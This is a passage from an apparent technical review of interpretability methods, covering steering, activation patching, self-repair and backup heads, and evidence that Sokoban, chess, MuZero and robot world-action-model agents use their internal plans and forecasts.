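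A steering vector in the first version of the task looked almost as effective, producing the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Shih and colleagues note that later layers could still have converted the vector into the state, or the model may hold a second copy of the state elsewhere.

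### Search methods that can fit anything

Causal abstraction tests a simple model of a network by translating the network's activations into the model's variables. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, the test provides no information about the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that perform the same task, there is a translation that matches the network to the algorithm.

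The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible translation can work out the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would do after the intervention, and return any activation that makes the network do the same. The translation then does the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

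The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also found a match in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on predicting who receives an object. The algorithm they tried to match to the models first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible translation, it matched the models' behaviour under intervention in 100% of cases, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

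In a smaller task, the choice of translation also changed where the network appeared to store information. Linear translations found two intermediate results easily in the early layers but poorly in the third, while flexible ones found them almost perfectly in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect translation exists. That translation may be impossible to learn from limited data, and it may fail on new inputs. This is a reason to test translations on new cases, but such tests are not a complete defence, because the 100% match was already on cases held out from training.

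Restricting the search to linear translations helps, but *Parasite Features* shows that these can also produce false matches. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under intervention does not establish where in the network each variable of the simple model is represented.

Tests on agents can also mislead in a simpler way, without a complicated translation. In the two-door example, a search for P in the observation-only agent can find the coordinate that carries O, because P and O always match. Swapping that coordinate changes the action every time it should under the simple model, so the agent appears to act on its prediction. Cases where the prediction is wrong can expose the mistake.

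### A check for each source of error

To look for off-distribution activations, a researcher can measure how far each edited activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the edited activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. By default, the library flags distances above 2. But for normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions, a typical natural distance is about √768, or 28, so this threshold would flag nearly every activation. The researcher can set a better threshold using natural activations that weren't used to calculate μ and Σ. The researcher should also check whether the edit activates units that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and repeat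 the test in several contexts.

To check for the subspace illusion, a researcher can patch in the whole activation from a run that differs only in the forecast. If that leaves the action unchanged, but patching along one direction changes it, the direction probably combines two unrelated parts. The researcher can also split the direction into the part that differs between the runs and the part that affects the output, and patch along each separately.

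Researchers can detect a fat-handed edit by testing it in cases where the same forecast should lead to different actions. If an edit makes the agent predict a trap on the right, an agent that wants to avoid the trap should go left, and one that wants to reach it should go right. If both go left, the edit has probably set the action directly, not through the forecast. With a robot vacuum cleaner, the researcher could insert the same forecast of a fall when the staircase is on its left and then when it is on its right, and check whether the robot turns away from the stairs each time.

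To check whether a search is too flexible, researchers can run it on an untrained copy of the network and on a deliberately false hypothesis, such as the rule that women take plural verbs. If it succeeds there too, its success on the real network is weak evidence that the network used the prediction.

Passing one of these checks does not make up for skipping another. For example, patching the whole activation avoids the subspace illusion, but it is the most fat-handed edit unless the two runs are closely matched.

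## Why can an edit have no effect when the prediction is used?

An agent may rely on a prediction and still act the same after a researcher edits that prediction. Another part of the network may take over when the prediction is gone. The edit may miss a copy of the prediction, come too late or be too weak. A habit may also lead to the same action as the prediction in every test.

### An agent with a fallback

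In the two-door example, suppose a *fallback agent* goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.8P when its prediction P is 0 or 1. If P has any other value, the agent uses the observation O instead and goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.8O. In ordinary episodes P is always 0 or 1, so the agent acts on its prediction alone.

A researcher can erase P by setting it to its average, 0.5, or reverse it by changing 1 to 0 and 0 to 1. Before the edit, every agent below goes left with probability 0.9 when the trap is on the right.

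| Agent | Goes left after P is erased | Goes left after P is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Observation-only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fallback | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Erasure makes the fallback agent look as if it ignores its prediction, but reversal changes its probability of going left by 0.8. Erasure tests whether the agent can choose the same action without the prediction, while reversal tests whether the prediction influences the choice, meaning that a different prediction would have led to a different action.

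Researchers should test reversal in both directions. The either-signal agent, which needs only one of O and P to put the trap on the right, changes its action when researchers insert that forecast but not when they remove it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for any component that responds to either of two inputs. Corrupting one input leaves the output unchanged, while restoring one input in a corrupted run restores the output.

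Some common edits neither remove nor reverse a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models that judge statements true or false. They paired statements that differ in one fact and placed every edit on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher gives a neuron, m is the neuron's average activation over the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Setting λ = 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, λ = 0 removes the difference between the statements, and λ = −1 reverses it.

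Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Researchers often "remove" a neuron by setting its activation to zero. This gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength, and λ = 2 on the false statement, which only doubles its strength.

### Self-repair in language models

Removing part of a language model often has less effect than expected because later parts make up for some of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

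For edits in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. An edit that removed 1 logit of direct support would therefore lower the answer's score by only about 0.3 logits. Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before; McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less after the edit.

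Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads from models in several families. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct word scored higher after the removal than before.

Part of this repair is a side effect of the edit. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output. Removing a head tends to make the total activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they regard their measure as rough.

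Rescaling explains much less in GPT-2 Small when the model completes sentences in which John gives something to Mary. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that normally supply the name. The model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads also made the model depend more on the backup heads, and about 80% of that increase remained when the researchers kept the rescaling fixed.

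Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. In their account, many later units are *counterweights*, which already push against a signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes the push against it. They modelled a later unit's contribution to the verdict as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested 81 units and found a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of them, 52 of which were counterweights. It also reports that the net contribution of the backups grew gradually as ten heads were removed one at a time from the model Pythia-410M.

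If a counterweight responds in proportion to a forecast, reversing the forecast also reverses the counterweight, which still offsets part of the change. Suppose a forecast adds 1 logit to the score for turning left, and a counterweight subtracts 0.7. Removing the forecast then lowers the score by 0.3, and reversing it lowers the score by 0.6. These are the forecast's total effects, and its direct effects are larger. The fallback agent's backup, by contrast, switches on only when the prediction is missing. The straight-line results come mainly from one true-or-false task, so they don't show how rare such switches are in other networks.

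### Two rocks and one bottle

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) explains the general problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit it at the same moment and either would have broken it alone, so taking one away changes nothing. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

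The either-signal agent's choice is overdetermined when the trap is on the right. The fallback agent is a case of preemption, because it uses the observation only if the prediction is missing. A researcher who removes one cause at a time, restoring each before removing the next, would find no effect in either agent.

Mueller says that this procedure finds the first cause in cases of preemption and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup is imperfect. In GPT-2 Small, for example, removing the three main heads still causes a drop of 0.28 logits, which is large enough to detect. The fallback agent's backup is perfect, so the procedure misses both causes.

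Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts of a network promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has some effect of its own. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) has since reported either-or connections in the circuit for completing names, mostly between functions in nearby layers.

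Patching does not avoid the problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component also depends on the state of the others. In the GPT-2 circuit, this makes some components look irrelevant and others look more important than they are.

### Editing several parts together

Joint edits can reveal a backup. In the fallback agent, let the researcher erase the prediction, the direct route from the observation, or both, each time by resetting the value to 0.5. With the trap on the right, either erasure alone leaves the probability of going left at 0.9, but both together lower it to 0.5. The extra effect of the joint edit is

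0.4 − 0 − 0 = 0.4

In the observation-only agent, erasing the direct route lowers the probability by 0.4 whether or not the prediction is also erased, so erasing both has no extra effect. Gong and colleagues found a large extra effect in GPT-2 Small, where removing the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

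However, joint removal doesn't show whether the agent normally follows the prediction or the observation. An agent that follows the observation and falls back on the prediction would give the same results in this test as one that follows the prediction and falls back on the observation. Reversing the prediction distinguishes them, because it changes the action only if the agent was already following the prediction.

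The number of possible joint edits grows quickly with the number of heads edited together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The main group and its backups total eleven heads, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size.

Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes the head with the largest effect, leaves it out, retests the others, and repeats. A complete greedy search through 144 heads takes only 10,440 tests. But the search has no good starting point if removing any single head has no effect. Mueller therefore also recommends inserting signals where they are absent, which would find either rock in the overdetermined case.

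Gong and colleagues search with less computation by starting from parts already known to matter. They removed the three main heads, then measured how much more each of the other 141 heads mattered than it had in the intact model. This takes 284 evaluations. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%.

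A researcher studying a forecast can use the same procedure. They can erase the forecast and look for parts that become more important, then erase it again while holding those parts at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 Small, holding the eight backups fixed this way reduced the model's performance by another 0.57 logits. Joint edits matter for predictions too, since in one language model editing heads had an effect only when several were edited together.

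### Copies, late edits and weak edits

A network may store the same prediction in several places. Suppose a robot has three copies of a prediction and acts on the majority. Reversing one copy never changes the action, because the other two still form a majority, but reversing any two always does. In a language model or robot policy, attention can copy a prediction to other tokens, so an edit at one token may leave usable copies elsewhere. Recurrent networks can also recompute the original prediction at the next step.

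After an erasure, a researcher can look for surviving copies of the forecast by training new probes on the edited network, at later layers and other tokens. The original probe isn't enough, because erasing the direction it uses will make it fail even if the network still holds the forecast in another form.

An edit can also come after the network has used the prediction. If a robot policy computes its motor command from the prediction in layer 10, changing the prediction in layer 15 has no effect on the command. McGrath and colleagues point out that an edit can affect only the layers downstream of it. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is early enough. In the object-counting networks, for example, a probe could read the count in the final layer, where it no longer affected the answer. Researchers should test several layers, starting with the earliest one where a probe can read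 the prediction.

Some edits are too weak to move the prediction across a decision threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it forecasts a fall with probability above 0.5 will still turn after an edit lowers the forecast from 0.95 to 0.6. Testing stronger edits would reveal the threshold, although very strong ones can push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

The next layer may also undo part of an edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language model, layers tend to reverse part of what the layer before them has just added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. For a small added vector Δ in certain directions, the next layer contributes approximately kΔ, which leaves

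Δ + kΔ = (1 + k)Δ

Many of the fifty strongest directions in a layer's contribution had a k near −1, so a small edit along them would almost entirely disappear. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why steering often needs very large vectors, but they did not test that explanation. Measuring the forecast again after the next layer would show how much of an edit remained.

### When habit and prediction agree

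A robot vacuum may have learned to turn left at the end of a hallway because it has always done so there. If a staircase is straight ahead, its prediction that it would fall also leads it to turn. Erasing the prediction changes nothing because the habit still makes the robot turn, and if the habit is strong enough, reversing the prediction may not change anything either. The robot could still depend on the prediction in a house it has never seen, where it has no such habit. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared robot policies, with access to a predicted future mattering much more in unfamiliar conditions.

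Tests should therefore include situations where the habit and the prediction would lead to different actions. In the hallway, an engineer could block off the stairs ahead and open a stairwell on the left, so that the robot's usual left turn would make it fall. If the robot goes straight, the engineer can replace the prediction with one from the old layout and see whether the robot turns left.

An effect is hard to find if habit and prediction disagree in too few of the test cases. Suppose reversing the prediction changes the probability of an action by 0.8 when they disagree and by 0 when they agree. If they disagree in 5% of test cases, the average effect is only 0.04. Estimating this effect to within half its size with 95% confidence takes 18,445 cases, by the sample-size bound for a difference between two probabilities. If the researcher tests only cases where habit and prediction disagree,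 47 are enough.

### When a null result counts

A *null result*, when a test finds no effect, is only evidence that an agent ignores its prediction if the test would probably have found an effect had there been one.

- The edit must have removed or changed the prediction wherever the agent could use it. New probes can check for copies. It also helps to find another output that depends on the prediction. For example, if a robot policy generates video, reversing its forecast of a fall should change whether the video shows one. After an erasure, the researcher should also hold any backups fixed or test a reversal.
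- The study must have been able to detect a small effect. Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would matter and report the range of effects that the data allow. They can also run the same test on a similar agent built to act only on its prediction, where the effect should be obvious. Edits that copy activations from random inputs need many samples, because, as McGrath and colleagues found, their effects vary widely with the input chosen.
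- The situations must have separated the prediction from habit, and the researcher must have checked that positive and negative effects didn't cancel in the average.

Suppose a researcher reverses the forecast of an observation-only agent in 2,952 randomly drawn cases where habit and forecast disagree. Probes in every later layer detect the reversed forecast, but the probability of going left rises by only 0.01 on average, and the changes in individual cases are similarly small. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is −0.04 to 0.06, so an effect of 0.8, or even 0.1, is very unlikely in such cases.

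## Do game-playing agents act on the plans found inside them?

Agents that play Sokoban act on their internal plans. When researchers edit the routes that these agents represent internally, the agents often follow the new routes, and when researchers wipe the stored routes, the agents solve far fewer levels. A chess network also appears to use information about later moves, at least in positions where looking ahead matters. MuZero searches a learned model before every move, so its simulations influence its moves by design, but switching the search off after training often changes the score little.

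### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. MuZero meets these conditions because its designers gave it a model and a search procedure. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether a model-free agent could learn to meet them too, so their definition doesn't specify how the agent must predict consequences.

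Sokoban is a good game for this test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level unsolvable. After training on 900,000 levels, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. The probes' predictions of where the agent will step and where it will push boxes, mapped across the board's 64 squares, usually form connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues call this map the agent's plan.

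The agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of upcoming actions. Bush and colleagues tested for a list by training probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares.

### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

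To test whether the map influences behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each with a short route and a longer one. In one set, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route.

The researchers added the "never" vector to the short route at every step of the episode. They added the direction vector to the square at the start of the long route only until the agent had stepped onto it or pushed the box off it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with standard deviations over five sets of random vectors.

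| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The probe vectors did better than random vectors in every comparison, but the random results vary widely. In layer 3, five sets of random vectors sent the agent the long way in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9. Since success rates can't be negative, at least one set must have worked in more than two thirds of levels. This may be because any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it, and the level has only one other route. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

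Further tests fit this explanation. When Bush and colleagues left out the edits on the short route, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so much of the effect on the agent's path came from suppressing the short route. Weak edits didn't change the plan enough, and very strong ones worked less well, probably because they pushed the activations off-distribution.

Bush and colleagues used the same method to steer two other recurrent agents with different numbers of layers and a network without recurrence, although two of the three needed vectors four times as strong. In the agent with nine layers, edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, where the probes were slightly more accurate. In the network without recurrence, edits worked very well in the first layer, although probes decoded the plan more accurately in later layers.

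### Did the edits change a plan or write an action?

Because the probes' labels came from the agent's own later behaviour, the vector for "right" could include a direct command to push right. The researchers also repeated the edit at every step, so they may have been steering each move separately instead of changing a plan that the agent then carried out.

In Sokoban, the agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right, so following the new route can require walking around the box first. A command to push right would not produce that walk, so the box's route is less likely to be acting as just such a command.

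A third set of levels provides better evidence. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another target lies at the entrance, and pushing the box beside it onto that target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The unedited agent solved none of the 200 levels. At the entrance square, Bush and colleagues added the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. Although this edit concerned the agent's later path and not the box, in layer 2 it often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Adding a new direction for the box itself worked no better than adding random vectors in layer 2, but much better than the path edit in layer 3.

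This result is hard to explain as a command written into the network, because the edit was to a later step than the action it changed. It suggests that layer 2, or the connection from layer 2 to layer 3, compares the agent's path with the box's route and changes the route if they conflict. The edit also helped the agent solve a level it otherwise fails, which a mere disturbance would be unlikely to do.

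### Edits on ordinary difficult levels

Handcrafted levels with two clear routes may make an agent unusually easy to steer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection, using their own agent with the same architecture. They also used a more precise edit. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

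h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) p / ‖p‖²

Here h is the activation and p is the probe's vector for the chosen direction. They also set the scores for the other directions and for "never" to 0. This comes closer to fixing the prediction at a known value than ordinary steering does.

In about 24,000 cases, editing a single square changed the next move as intended 49.3% of the time for the direction of a box, but only 7.1% of the time for the direction of the agent. Because the unedited agent would have chosen a different direction, these shares are also average treatment effects.

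Many of the failed box edits specified a push that would have left the box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without trapping the box. By this looser measure, box edits succeeded in 82.5% of cases and agent edits in 20.7%.

Probe accuracy did not predict well whether edits would work. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2, between the 72.3 for the agent's direction and the 86.4 for the box's direction, but edits made with it had the intended effect in only 5.5% of cases.

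Differences between the experiments may explain why the effect for the agent's direction was weak when success rates in the handcrafted levels were above 90%. Bush and colleagues suppressed a whole route throughout an episode and measured which of two routes the agent eventually took, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and measured one move. Later work also found that the representation of the agent's path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box; during a push, the box's route determines the move.

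When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped applying an edit that had imposed a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. An imposed plan lasted only if it was about as good as the alternative. The agent therefore keeps revising its plan based on what it sees, which explains why the handcrafted tests needed repeated edits. For the same reason, a success rate under repeated editing is weak evidence of how long a single edited plan would last.

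### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues' evidence for evaluation consists mostly of examples. In one level, the map decoded by the probes first shows a short route that would push a box into a corridor and block the agent's way to another box. A few rounds of computation later, the map shows a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In other examples, the map first shows two boxes going to the same target, then shows one of them going elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the map changed to a route around it. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in only some levels.

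Such examples don't show how often the agent revises bad plans. A map can also improve without the agent comparing consequences, since a network that gradually fills in a route from incomplete cues would make early mistakes that later disappear.

The edited levels offer related evidence. A few steps after an edit, the probes often read a complete new route, including squares the researchers had not touched. This shows the network fits the rest of the plan to the edited part. Again, Bush and colleagues give examples but no figure for how often this happened.

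In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues gave the agent 15 extra rounds of computation by forcing it to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The extra time made the map a better predictor of what the agent then did, and it also helped the agent solve more levels. The better prediction alone could mean that the map records a decision made elsewhere as that decision becomes settled. In another set of levels, which had blocked corridors, the agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long, but three steps when the corridors were 14 squares long. We would expect this if the agent extends a route backwards from the far end of the corridor and changes its first push only when the route reaches the entrance.

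The edits to the corridor levels fit the same account. Waiting extends the agent's path back to the entrance, and adding that part of the path by hand helps the agent solve the level without waiting. To test whether the agent needs this change, researchers could let it wait while holding the entrance square at its original value. If the agent still pushed the box aside, waiting would have helped in some other way.

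The agent also appears to give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. They tend to begin when the plan is poor, with an average F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. The plan also improves about 60% faster during a circle. Making the agent wait six steps before it acted removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to matter mainly because they give the network more time.

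The agent also tended to reject edits that would have left a box stuck, as we would expect if it checks where a push leads. But Taufeeque and colleagues suggest these edits may instead have failed because they changed only one square and the others still held contradictory information. They also looked for a representation of how good each plan is and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

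### How the network builds a route

A second study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined its weights to find out how it makes a plan. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. The study found that 59 of them, which it calls *path channels*, represent future movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

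The network builds a route in stages:

1. It marks short stretches of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, extend each stretch by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along a route that leads to an obstacle, which erases it and lets another route take its place.
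4. If several directions compete at a square, each suppresses the others until the strongest one remains.

The researchers tested the competition between routes by editing the network's weights. In a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other starting right, the network normally settled on one. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. Four other networks from separate training runs had the same kinds of kernels and competition.

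The agent meets the evaluation condition if checking whether a route works is enough, but not if evaluation requires ranking complete plans by their predicted rewards. The extension kernels encode where a box or the agent will be after a move, so they contain part of a model of the game. The network tests whether a plan is possible by erasing routes that run into obstacles, but it does not seem to add up the rewards and penalties of whole plans and compare the totals. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is, but note that the activations don't reflect the penalty for each extra step.

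To test whether the agent needs its stored plan, the researchers wiped the information its path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current board. This is gentler than setting a channel to zero throughout, because the new values stay closer to ordinary ones. Wiping the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. This control matches the number of channels but not what they store, and wiping the other channels should do less damage anyway because most of them hold short-term information that the network can recompute immediately. The experiment shows that the agent needs the information carried over in the path channels. The evidence that this information is a plan comes from what the channels predict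 and how editing them changes the agent's moves.

In 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited different groups of channels and recorded how often they could make the agent take a different action. They compared the results with the earlier probes.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
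| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The edits that succeed most often are the least informative about planning, because they change channels that hold only the agent's next action and so set that action directly. A researcher who ranked edits by success alone would pick these channels and miss the plan that feeds into them.

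Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This description fits the agent-direction probe but is too strong for the box-direction probe, whose edits worked almost as often as direct edits to the box channels.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks of this type have one cell for each square of the board and update each cell from its neighbours, which suits them to drawing routes. The chess program Leela Chess Zero provides a different test. Its *policy network* takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The program normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but researchers can run the network alone. If the network then uses later moves to choose the current one, it must work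 them out internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a chess-playing network on tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They patched activations at individual squares and measured how far the odds of the correct first move fell. Patching the squares a piece would move to later in the line had unusually large effects. They also disabled attention heads to find out which connections carry information about these later moves.

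However, an activation at a square can hold more than a forecast. The square where a later capture will happen may already matter because a piece attacks it now, and patching the activation would change that information too. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe precisely how the network looks ahead. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so their tests don't show whether the network compares several lines. Because they selected positions that favour looking ahead, the results don't show how much looking ahead matters in ordinary games.

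In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far and in what way it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. Considering several sequences is a step towards meeting the evaluation condition, but the network would also have to choose between them by their consequences.

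Look-ahead can also occur without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network's output gives the correct move only a residual probability. The paper examines whether the look-ahead fails on these puzzles or is overridden, and its subtitle states that learned priors override it. In such a case, an edit to the look-ahead could lower the probability of the correct move without changing the wrong move the network chooses, so a study that recorded only the chosen move would find no effect.

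### Switching off MuZero's search

MuZero's search is much easier to remove than a plan inside a Sokoban network. A programmer can skip the search and let the agent take its move directly from the policy network. This creates no unusual activations, because the policy network works the same way whether or not a search follows.

Hamrick and colleagues found that removing the search after training made little difference in most of the tasks they tested. They conclude that search mainly helps by giving the policy better targets to learn from and generating more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning also often did as well as deeper, more complex planning, so the long imagined sequences may contribute little in many tasks.

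This is probably because the policy network has learned from the search results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches. After enough training, the move the network favors without search is usually the same one that search selects.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents in unfamiliar situations. Searching at test time improved performance only slightly, and only if the model was highly accurate. A poor model might fail to help because its simulations lead to worse moves about as often as better ones, or because they leave the moves unchanged. The score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

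Search may change many of an agent's moves even when it barely changes the score. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to return a ball, and many different movements between hits lead to the same return, so search could change a large share of them without affecting the score. To measure its influence on moves, a researcher could run the agent on the same saved positions with and without search and count how often its choices differ. The closest match to editing a route in Sokoban would be to lower the value that MuZero's model predicts for one imagined future and see how often the agent then avoids the move that leads there.

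## Do robot policies act on the futures they imagine?

Some robot policies do act on the futures they imagine. If a policy can read its imagined video while it chooses its actions, reversing the order of the frames changes the robot's movements and makes it fail more often. But one pass through the video part of the network, before any picture has emerged from the noise, can provide nearly all of the benefit of imagining the video. In Fast-WAM, a world action model that generates no video when it acts, the forecast that remains in the network seems to have only a small effect on the actions.

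### How a world action model generates video and actions

A world action model turns random numbers into a video and a series of motor commands, in a process called *denoising*. In training, the correct answer y is either the actions from a demonstration or the frames that really followed. The training program mixes it with random noise ε:

yₜ = (1 − t)y + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the correct answer, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to estimate ε − y, the noise minus the answer. To act, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small fraction of its estimate.

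Suppose the correct motor command y is 2 and the noise ε is −1, so the difference ε − y is −3. If the network estimates this difference correctly, each of ten equal steps adds 0.3, and the command moves from −1 to 2.

Fast-WAM generates 32 actions at a time in ten steps like these. It has a five-billion-parameter video part, which began as an ordinary video generator, and a one-billion-parameter action part. During training, it processes tokens for the current camera image, future frames and actions, and an *attention mask* determines which tokens can use information from which others.

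Designs differ mainly in what the action tokens can read. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes four ways of bringing in the future:

- The policy generates a video first and then works out which actions would produce it.
- The action part reads features from inside the video model, without waiting for a finished video.
- The policy denoises video and actions together.
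- The policy predicts video only as a training exercise, as Fast-WAM does.

One intermediate case is a policy called Faster-WAM, whose action part reads only a few selected representations of the future, according to *SteerTrace* (2026).

*Future tokens* are the positions in the network reserved for future frames, and *imagined content* is what those positions depict after denoising. A policy can benefit from future tokens even when they contain only noise.

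### What a policy loses without the future

In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues asked whether a policy needs to imagine the future when it acts, or only to predict it during training. Fast-WAM, which trains on video prediction but doesn't generate video when it acts, did slightly better on the RoboTwin tasks than the two versions that did. Removing video prediction from training lowered the score by eight percentage points.

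However, these tests contained little that was new to the policies. Half of the trials took place in scenes with random variations, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations.

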